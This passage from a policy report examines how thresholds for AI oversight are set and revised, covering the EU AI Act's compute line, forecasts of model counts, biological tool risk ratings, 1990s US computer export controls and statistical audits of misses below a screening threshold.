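Under the Act, the Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This remedy for missed models probably works less well than the one for false alarms, because a developer above the threshold has a reason to present evidence in its favour, while one below it has little reason to draw attention to itself.

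### Amending the EU's line

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that doesn't require a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technological advances, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission might lower the threshold because better algorithms let smaller training runs produce dangerous abilities, or raise it if more efficient hardware lets more developers exceed 10²⁵ operations than the AI Office can handle.

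In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months, and the rules were due to become enforceable in August.

### How many models will cross a fixed line?

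Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above various thresholds through 2028. They begin with the total computation used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold growth, from a detailed forecast of chips and spending, and 6.3-fold growth, from training runs between 2017 and 2023. They gave the lower rate three times as much weight, and acknowledge that this choice was subjective.

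They then assume that 40% of the computation will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research and running finished models.

Finally, Kumar and Manning divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In past data, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90% of the year's total. The number of models depends heavily on how much computation the largest one uses. At most two models can be that large if it uses half of the total, compared with 20 if it uses 5%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

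| Year | Total above 10²⁵ operations by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of forecasts count every model released so far, while the last counts only that year's releases. In the median forecast, about 22 new models cross 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A regulator's workload would roughly double over those three years if it examined only new models, and nearly quadruple if it also supervised all the older ones.

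Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more staff, lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models. But a growing workload doesn't mean the threshold is too low. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations was dangerous in 2023, one trained with the same amount in 2028 may be at least as dangerous, even if 164 others have crossed the threshold. The forecast counts models without estimating how many could help someone do serious harm.

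The forecast also doesn't count exactly the models that the EU will regulate. Some of the models it counts will be available only outside the EU, such as in China, and the Act may not cover image and video generators or models released before August 2025. But the Act may cover some companies that modify existing models, which the forecast leaves out.

### Lines that move with the largest model

A regulator could instead cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far. In the forecast, this relative threshold covers 14 to 16 new models a year, so a team of constant size could keep up.

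A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run works much like a platform's rule of reviewing a fixed number of the highest scores, and has the same weakness. It stops covering some models because others have grown, whether or not the models it drops have become any safer. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the largest training run kept growing at that rate, a threshold set at a tenth of it would reach the size of today's largest run in 17 to 20 months. A new model of that size would then escape the rules, although better training methods would probably make it more capable than today's largest model.

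Whether a model becomes less dangerous as it falls behind the frontier depends on the type of danger. A model that finds software flaws may become less of a threat once defenders have much stronger models to find and repair the same flaws, but a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon is just as useful to the novice after a larger model exists. Kumar and Manning likewise say that the choice between a fixed compute threshold and one that moves with the frontier depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

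One developer could also shift a relative threshold for everyone else. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A run ten times as large would raise it to 5 × 10²⁶ and exempt nearly every other new model from the rules. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret.

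A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute, can be stricter than the EU's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations when the largest models are small. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a relative threshold would have been half the EU's. By April 2025 developers had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which put the relative threshold above the EU's.

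### Checking the forecast against later counts

Kumar and Manning tested their method by estimating the number of models in each year from 2020 to 2023. Every actual count fell within their 90% range, but this was easier than predicting the future because they had used data from those years to build the method. For the end of 2024, they estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ operations, compared with 24 in the records of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. They had set the size of that year's largest model to match Epoch's data, which helped.

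Epoch had counted about 30 such models by April 2025, on course for the forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of the year.

Later counts are too unreliable to confirm or refute the forecast for 2026. The website Tech Jacks Solutions cites Epoch data from May 2026 as reportedly showing more than 30 models above the line. If the true number was only just above 30, growth had nearly stopped and the forecast was too high, but "more than 30" could also mean 60. The same website gave Epoch's count for April as 12 "notable" models, which is fewer than Epoch had counted a year earlier and may use a narrower definition.

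Kumar and Manning's source data have gaps too. They used Epoch's list of notable models, which includes a model only if, for example, it is widely cited, expensive or used by more than a million people a month. The list misses few models near the frontier but many smaller ones. Today's threshold is near the frontier, but as the largest models move further above it, such lists may miss more of the models just over the threshold.

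### Sorting biological tools without a compute line

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins, predict the properties of viruses and plan experiments. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats it as an open question how well compute predicts the risk from these tools. Many need only modest compute, so a compute threshold low enough to catch them would also catch a vast number of unrelated models.

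RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, therefore assessed individual tools for their 2025 Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers found 1,131 tools by searching the scientific literature and asking experts. They narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They gave each of the 57 a combined score for its capacity for misuse, maturity and availability.

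| Tier | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action case by case |
| Remaining tools | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that several Red tools can do things such as predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. The same prediction could help a vaccine maker prepare for new variants. A Red rating is therefore similar to an alert, and Zakaria recommends that experts test the priority tools in more depth.

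The researchers picked the 57 tools for variety from among the more advanced ones, not at random, so 23% is not the share of all biological tools that deserve a Red rating. If the same share of the 367 shortlisted tools deserved it, there would be about 84 instead of 13, but the true number could be much lower or higher.

Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed, probably to avoid showing attackers which ones to look for. That makes sense, but it prevents the makers of a wrongly rated tool from objecting and other specialists from pointing out a dangerous tool that the researchers missed.

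The ratings also go out of date. More than half of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. RAND is building an observatory that will use a language model to read technical descriptions of new tools and help choose which ones experts should examine. This could make regular updates practical, but a tool whose description leaves out a dangerous use might never reach an expert.

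General lists of AI models may not help much in finding such tools. Manlangit and colleagues found several versions of the protein-design tool RFdiffusion in a specialised database, but only the original in a general one.

More than 60% of the Red tools are open source. Availability raises a tool's score because more people can misuse it, but nobody can recall the copies, as with published model weights. A high-scoring tool can therefore be a serious danger that a regulator can do little about.

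### American export controls on fast computers

The United States faced this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep powerful computers from foreign weapons programmes. The export controls used MTOPS, which measures how many million operations a computer could theoretically perform each second. MTOPS measures speed, whereas training compute is a total, but ordinary products soon exceeded the MTOPS thresholds too. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the controls changed.

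| Year | Speed above which exports needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996, the thresholds in the table applied to countries such as China, Russia and India. Military buyers there faced a lower threshold of 2,000 MTOPS until 2000. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, a new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold.

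Setting the threshold too low also created a backlog. A 1997 law required officials to check how buyers in these countries used every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS. In January 2002, officials still had about 700 inspections to do, some for computers by then too slow to need a licence.

Buyers could also avoid the controls by linking slower machines. GAO's *Export Controls*, a December 2000 report by the audit office of the US Congress, called the system ineffective for this reason. At the time, exporting a computer above 28,000 MTOPS required a licence, but people had linked uncontrolled computers to reach 70,000.

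### Availability and harm

The government raised the thresholds mainly because it believed it could no longer control the machines below them, which did not mean those machines were harmless. GAO (1998) described a study projecting that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable worldwide by 1997. The study also found that many American national-security programmes used computers of about 7,000 MTOPS, so ending controls on slower machines released some that were close to the speed needed for military work.

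Some military work needed far less computing power. The American F-22 fighter was designed on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In the 1990s, Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory after the United States had refused to approve such exports. American officials thought the machines important enough to spend two years negotiating their removal.

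Auditors repeatedly criticised the government for failing to distinguish availability from safety. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony to Congress in 2000, said that officials had not specified which security interests they were protecting at each level of computer speed. It also said that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials used to justify raising the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government's justification for the 2002 increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, also focused on availability.

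Even the claim of availability could be wrong. The government had predicted that fast servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would become widely available in early 2002. According to IT World Canada, GAO found later that year that this had not happened and that officials had relied too much on evidence from the computer industry. A regulator that raises a compute threshold based on a forecast could make the same mistake, particularly if the forecast comes from companies that would benefit.

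Raising a threshold because comparable products are widely available can still make sense. Under the cost rule, a review is worth only as much as the harm it can prevent. If a buyer can get an equally fast computer elsewhere, refusing to export one prevents little harm, however dangerous the buyer is. The computer industry made this argument, and it also applies to AI models whose weights anyone can download.

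The argument is weaker for models that developers keep on their own servers. The AI Act requires a developer to test its model and reduce the risks, which the developer can still do when a hundred other companies have similar models. Export licences, by contrast, try to keep a product away from foreign buyers, so widespread sales of fast computers undermined them. More models above 10²⁵ operations give the AI Office more work, but they don't make the Act's duties unenforceable in that way.

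Export officials also learned that a weapons programme needs more than computing power. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests, which few countries have, so the same computer could be much more useful to one buyer than to another. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, but this was another measure of speed and didn't solve the problem. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found that the official case for the threshold did not fully meet the law's requirements.

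## How can a threshold be justified, checked and revised?

American officials raised the limit on computer exports almost a thousandfold without saying what harm each new level would prevent. A tester can avoid this mistake by explaining why it chose its threshold and what evidence would lead it to revise that choice. It might base the explanation on the harm it will accept, a comparison with human experts, the scores of benign systems, or the expected growth of AI abilities.

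### Working down from acceptable harm

A developer can justify an alert threshold by deciding how much expected harm it will accept and estimating the score above which models would cause more. Models above that score need safeguards, and the threshold goes slightly below it. The developer needs evidence for every step between a test score and real harm, including how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

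Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply these steps for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculated

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and subtracted the harm they would expect without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Their evidence about capability came from a test in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. By their calculation, giving the public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow.

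Most of the inputs are the researchers' guesses, and global damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, which defenders' AI may be good at stopping. If it stopped all of these, and global damage was at the bottom of the range, the added harm would still be about $3.7 billion. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm is therefore much safer than any of the exact figures.

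Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards if a model completes the whole attack even once. They justify this threshold by the fact that no model before 2026 had done so, not by the dollar estimate. The change from no successes to some shows a new ability, but only a harm estimate can show that harm becomes unacceptable at that point.

Their rule for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is also looser than it appears. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with their method, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross in 40% of tests with ten attempts and 92% of tests with 50. They do require testers to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, which stops a developer from choosing whichever values suit it.

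The researchers found too little evidence to calculate a threshold for biological weapons. Most tests measure knowledge useful for planning an attack, and specialists have no agreed way to test how much AI helps someone stabilise or spread a biological agent.

### Comparing models with experts

A developer can instead compare its model with human experts. If attackers lack expertise, a model far below expert level probably can't give them everything they need. This argument holds only if the test measures skills that an attack depends on and the experts had a fair chance to do well.

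METR's template for companies behind the frontier sets its early thresholds well below the scores of both experts and leading models. For one set of questions about laboratory procedures, it lists scores of 79% for experts and 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview. On another biology test, the average expert scored 38.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 33%. An "expert level" score can therefore be above or below 50%, depending on the test.

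Comparing a model with experts can mislead because an attacker who doesn't use the model won't necessarily hire an expert instead. A novice with nobody to ask could benefit greatly from a model that is worse than any specialist. An organised group could run thousands of copies of a mediocre model at once. These are good reasons to set the threshold below expert level, but the experts' scores alone aren't enough to determine how far below.

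### Using the scores of benign systems

A platform with few harmful examples might set its threshold at the score that only 1% of benign uploads exceed, reasoning that uploads with such unusual scores deserve a closer look. This also makes the workload predictable. The method requires a representative sample of benign uploads, since harmful ones hidden in the sample would push the threshold up.

However, it does not show how many harmful uploads the platform will catch. On the invented platform, a 1% limit gives a threshold of 2.33, which catches 37 of the 100 harmful uploads. Suppose ordinary uploads then change in style and their scores rise by half a point. To keep the limit at 1%, the platform would have to raise its threshold to 2.83, which catches only 20 harmful uploads.

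Raising the threshold in this case at least prevents many false alarms, because a change in style doesn't make ordinary uploads dangerous. The same rule is much worse for a capability test, because a regulator that reviewed only the top 5% of each year's models would leave the other 95% unreviewed even if every model could help someone build a weapon.

### Leaving room for growth

Google tries to leave a large enough margin between its alert threshold and the dangerous level. A developer choosing that margin needs to know how fast scores have been rising and how soon it will test again. METR's template requires a new evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model uses four times as much effective training compute as the last one evaluated, which limits how long scores can rise between tests.

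Anterola and colleagues' figures for Anthropic's models show how quickly a margin can disappear. On the 32-step cyber test, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview completed 22 in April. Neither Opus model ever completed the whole attack, but Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts. In February, a developer that tracked only complete attacks would have seen no progress to extrapolate, although the average number of steps completed was already rising.

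A model can also fail every attempt at a task it is sometimes able to do. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5% because it failed all ten attempts, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. The margin has to allow for this uncertainty as well as for growth.

METR suggests that AI companies publish two scores for each dangerous capability. If a model scores below the lower one, the company is confident that it lacks the capability. The higher one is the company's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. Outsiders can then compare the margin between the two scores with recent progress.

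### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds because the public cares about harm, and a capability matters only if it leads to harm. Stating the acceptable harm in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. If the company uses the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths, it can avoid accidentally being stricter about biology than about cyberattacks.

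Few developers' policies would allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 10% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability above which the company would find such harm unacceptable.

Koessler and colleagues advise against basing decisions on risk thresholds alone, because there are few past incidents from which to estimate risk, and a company under pressure could lower its estimate instead of admitting that it had exceeded its limit. There is also no standard limit to copy from other industries. Among the industries and countries the paper cites, the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in 100 billion to one in a million.

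They would therefore let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too high, if the capability is very beneficial or the estimate is unreliable. This is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that risk thresholds were meant to remove. The company should at least have to record its reason for keeping the threshold.

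Gekker and colleagues also recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds. In their view, a good threshold is convenient to measure and closely tied to the threat, and experts can easily agree whether a model has crossed it. They consider the last property crucial and want any arguments about the threshold to take place while testers are designing the evaluation, before anyone knows which product the threshold will delay.

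Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons lacks that property. Anterola and colleagues report that the company said in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the threshold. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's policy had no threshold at all, so nothing in it required a response when Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Anthropic could still choose to add safeguards, but outsiders had no rule to hold it to. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated it as "High" capability and added safeguards.

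A test score is easier to agree on than a risk estimate, but it can be the wrong measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that analyses of capability often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how harm would come about. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise calls capabilities an incomplete picture of risk.

A developer can follow both recommendations by using risk estimates to set the threshold before testing and then keeping to it. If new evidence during a test suggests that the threshold is too high, the developer can always add safeguards. If the threshold seems too low, the developer can wait until the next round of tests to raise it. Waiting leads to some needless reviews, but it prevents the developer from changing the rule to suit a model it already wants to release.

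### Looking for misses below the threshold

A tester needs to find out what even a carefully chosen threshold misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reviewing only the cases above a threshold can never put a useful limit on the number missed below it. Reviewers therefore have to sample the cases below the threshold. The number they must examine is roughly proportional to the total number of such cases divided by the number of misses they want to rule out.

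At a threshold of 2, about 97,700 of the invented platform's monthly uploads fall below it, and 50 of them are harmful. If reviewers examine 3,000 of these uploads at random and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 98 harmful uploads got through. Even with 50 harmful uploads present, a sample of this size would contain none of them about 21% of the time, so finding none doesn't show whether the screen misses no harmful uploads or half of them. To rule out even ten misses, the reviewers would have to examine about 25,000 uploads without finding a harmful one, which would take the whole team more than ten months.

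Reviewers' mistakes weaken the limit further. If they recognise only 60% of the harmful uploads they see, there could still be about 163 harmful uploads even when they find none in 3,000.

The platform can estimate recall by combining the sample with its confirmed cases. It caught 50 harmful uploads and missed at most 98, so recall is at least 34%. Assuming that it missed none because the sample contained none would give a recall of 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that this assumption gives people who check their own work a reason to draw small samples, which are less likely to include a miss.

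People can also get a clean result by repeating the test until one appears. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this problem in searches for legal documents. Lawyers sample the documents that their software set aside, and if they find a relevant one, they retrain the software and sample again until they find none. On the invented platform, six separate samples of 3,000 would give at least one clean result about 76% of the time, even if the screen never improved. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the tester to fix both the screen and the rules of the audit before looking at any results.

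The platform can learn more by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where harmful uploads are more common. About 34 of the 50 missed uploads are among the 13,600 that score between 1 and 2. A sample of 3,000 from this range would contain seven or eight harmful uploads on average, compared with one or two if drawn from everything below the threshold. Webber recommends this kind of sampling when some groups are known to contain more relevant cases than others.

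Sampling mostly from just below the threshold reveals little about low scores, where disguised files would be. If the platform examined 2,500 uploads from just below the threshold and only 500 from the rest, and found nothing harmful among the 500, up to about 500 harmful uploads could still have low scores. A platform that worries more about disguise than about setting the threshold slightly wrong should sample more evenly across scores.

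A developer has too few models for any of these calculations, but it can still give a full review to a model that stayed below the alert threshold. Finding a dangerous ability would show that the threshold or the test was wrong, though a clean review would be little evidence about the next model.

### Is raising a threshold moving the goalposts?

When a developer raises a threshold because many of its models are crossing it, critics may reasonably suspect that it is changing the rule to avoid the consequences. This is more serious for a capability threshold, which determines which systems need safeguards, than for an alert threshold, which only determines which systems get a review. Mistakenly raising a capability threshold can expose the public to a model that the developer already knows is highly capable.

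In both cases, the developer needs evidence about the systems that the new threshold would release, not just a large number of alerts. Suppose the invented platform wants to raise its threshold from 1 to 2. It would avoid about 13,600 reviews a month, but about one in 400 of those uploads is harmful, so it would miss about 34 more harmful uploads a month. If the managers believe that a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, those misses outweigh the reviews saved. They may have to raise the threshold anyway because they lack staff, but they should then say openly that they are accepting the additional misses.

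Under Google's framework, staff may move an alert threshold after a model crosses it only if they find that the model is far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable. These conditions are sensible, but Google itself judges whether they are met. Staff may also adjust the thresholds or test more often when rapid progress has made the margin too small.

Changing a capability threshold needs stronger evidence. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic found many models already meet this threshold if it is read literally. The company said this reading doesn't match the risks it is concerned about and that it will probably revise the wording.

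Anthropic may be right that the old wording was too broad, since an answer that saves an expert a day in the library could count as significant help without making a catastrophe more likely. But Anthropic noticed this after its models had arguably met the description, and a company in that position would want new wording whether or not the old wording was bad. As with Google's revised biological threshold, results for the same models under both versions would help address the suspicion that the wording changed for convenience. Anthropic could also keep its safeguards in place until outsiders have examined those results.

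All 12 developers' policies in METR's survey include a procedure for updates. A strict one might follow METR's template, under which a committee must approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company must publish the new version, keep links to the old ones and maintain a list of changes. This lets outsiders see whether thresholds ever move down as well as up, though it doesn't prove that any particular change is right.

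### A specimen justification

The following example shows how the invented platform might justify its threshold of 2. The platform reviews every alert and spreads its sample of 3,000 below-threshold uploads over a year. All the figures are made up, including the error rates on different kinds of benign adapter.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target | Adapters that somebody trained directly on child abuse material. An alert leads to a human review, never to an automatic block. |
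| Base-rate range | 0.05% to 0.15%. Reviewers confirm 50 harmful uploads a month, and the sample leaves room for up to 98 more. |
| False alarms | 20% of lawful adapters that depict children, 6% of lawful adult-content adapters and 1.2% of other benign uploads. |
| Workload | 2,323 alerts and 250 sampled uploads a month. The team can review 2,400, so it needs more staff. |
| Implied cost ratio | Missing a harmful upload is as bad as 90 to 270 needless reviews, depending on the base rate. |
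| Appeals | An uploader can ask a different reviewer to reconsider a removal within seven days. The platform publishes how many removals it reverses. |
| When to reconsider a lower threshold | The yearly sample contains four or more harmful uploads, which would suggest about 130 misses a month. |
| When to raise the threshold | The last 800 reviewed uploads in the range that would no longer trigger alerts include no harmful ones. The platform may try this once a year. |

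The rule for raising the threshold follows from the implied cost ratio. If none of 800 uploads is harmful, the true share is probably below about one in 270. At that share, reviewing these uploads isn't worthwhile even at the top of the platform's range for the cost of a miss. Limiting the platform to one attempt a year prevents it from repeating the check until it gets the result it wants.

Appeals will correct some wrongful removals, but they can't reveal harmful files the platform approved, because nobody appeals those approvals. The platform therefore can't drop the yearly sample to save staff time, even though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

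A developer has no meaningful base rate or false-positive rate, so it would need a different document. The document could describe the threat, the score at which a model becomes dangerous, the margin for growth, and the findings that would persuade the developer's experts that a model above the alert threshold is still far from dangerous.

If the platform states its reasons for a threshold, people can object to them. A children's book illustrator can point out that the platform sends one in five lawful adapters like theirs to review. A child-protection group that thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews can argue for a threshold of about 1, and the platform would then have to either pay for more reviewers or defend treating a miss as less serious than the group does.
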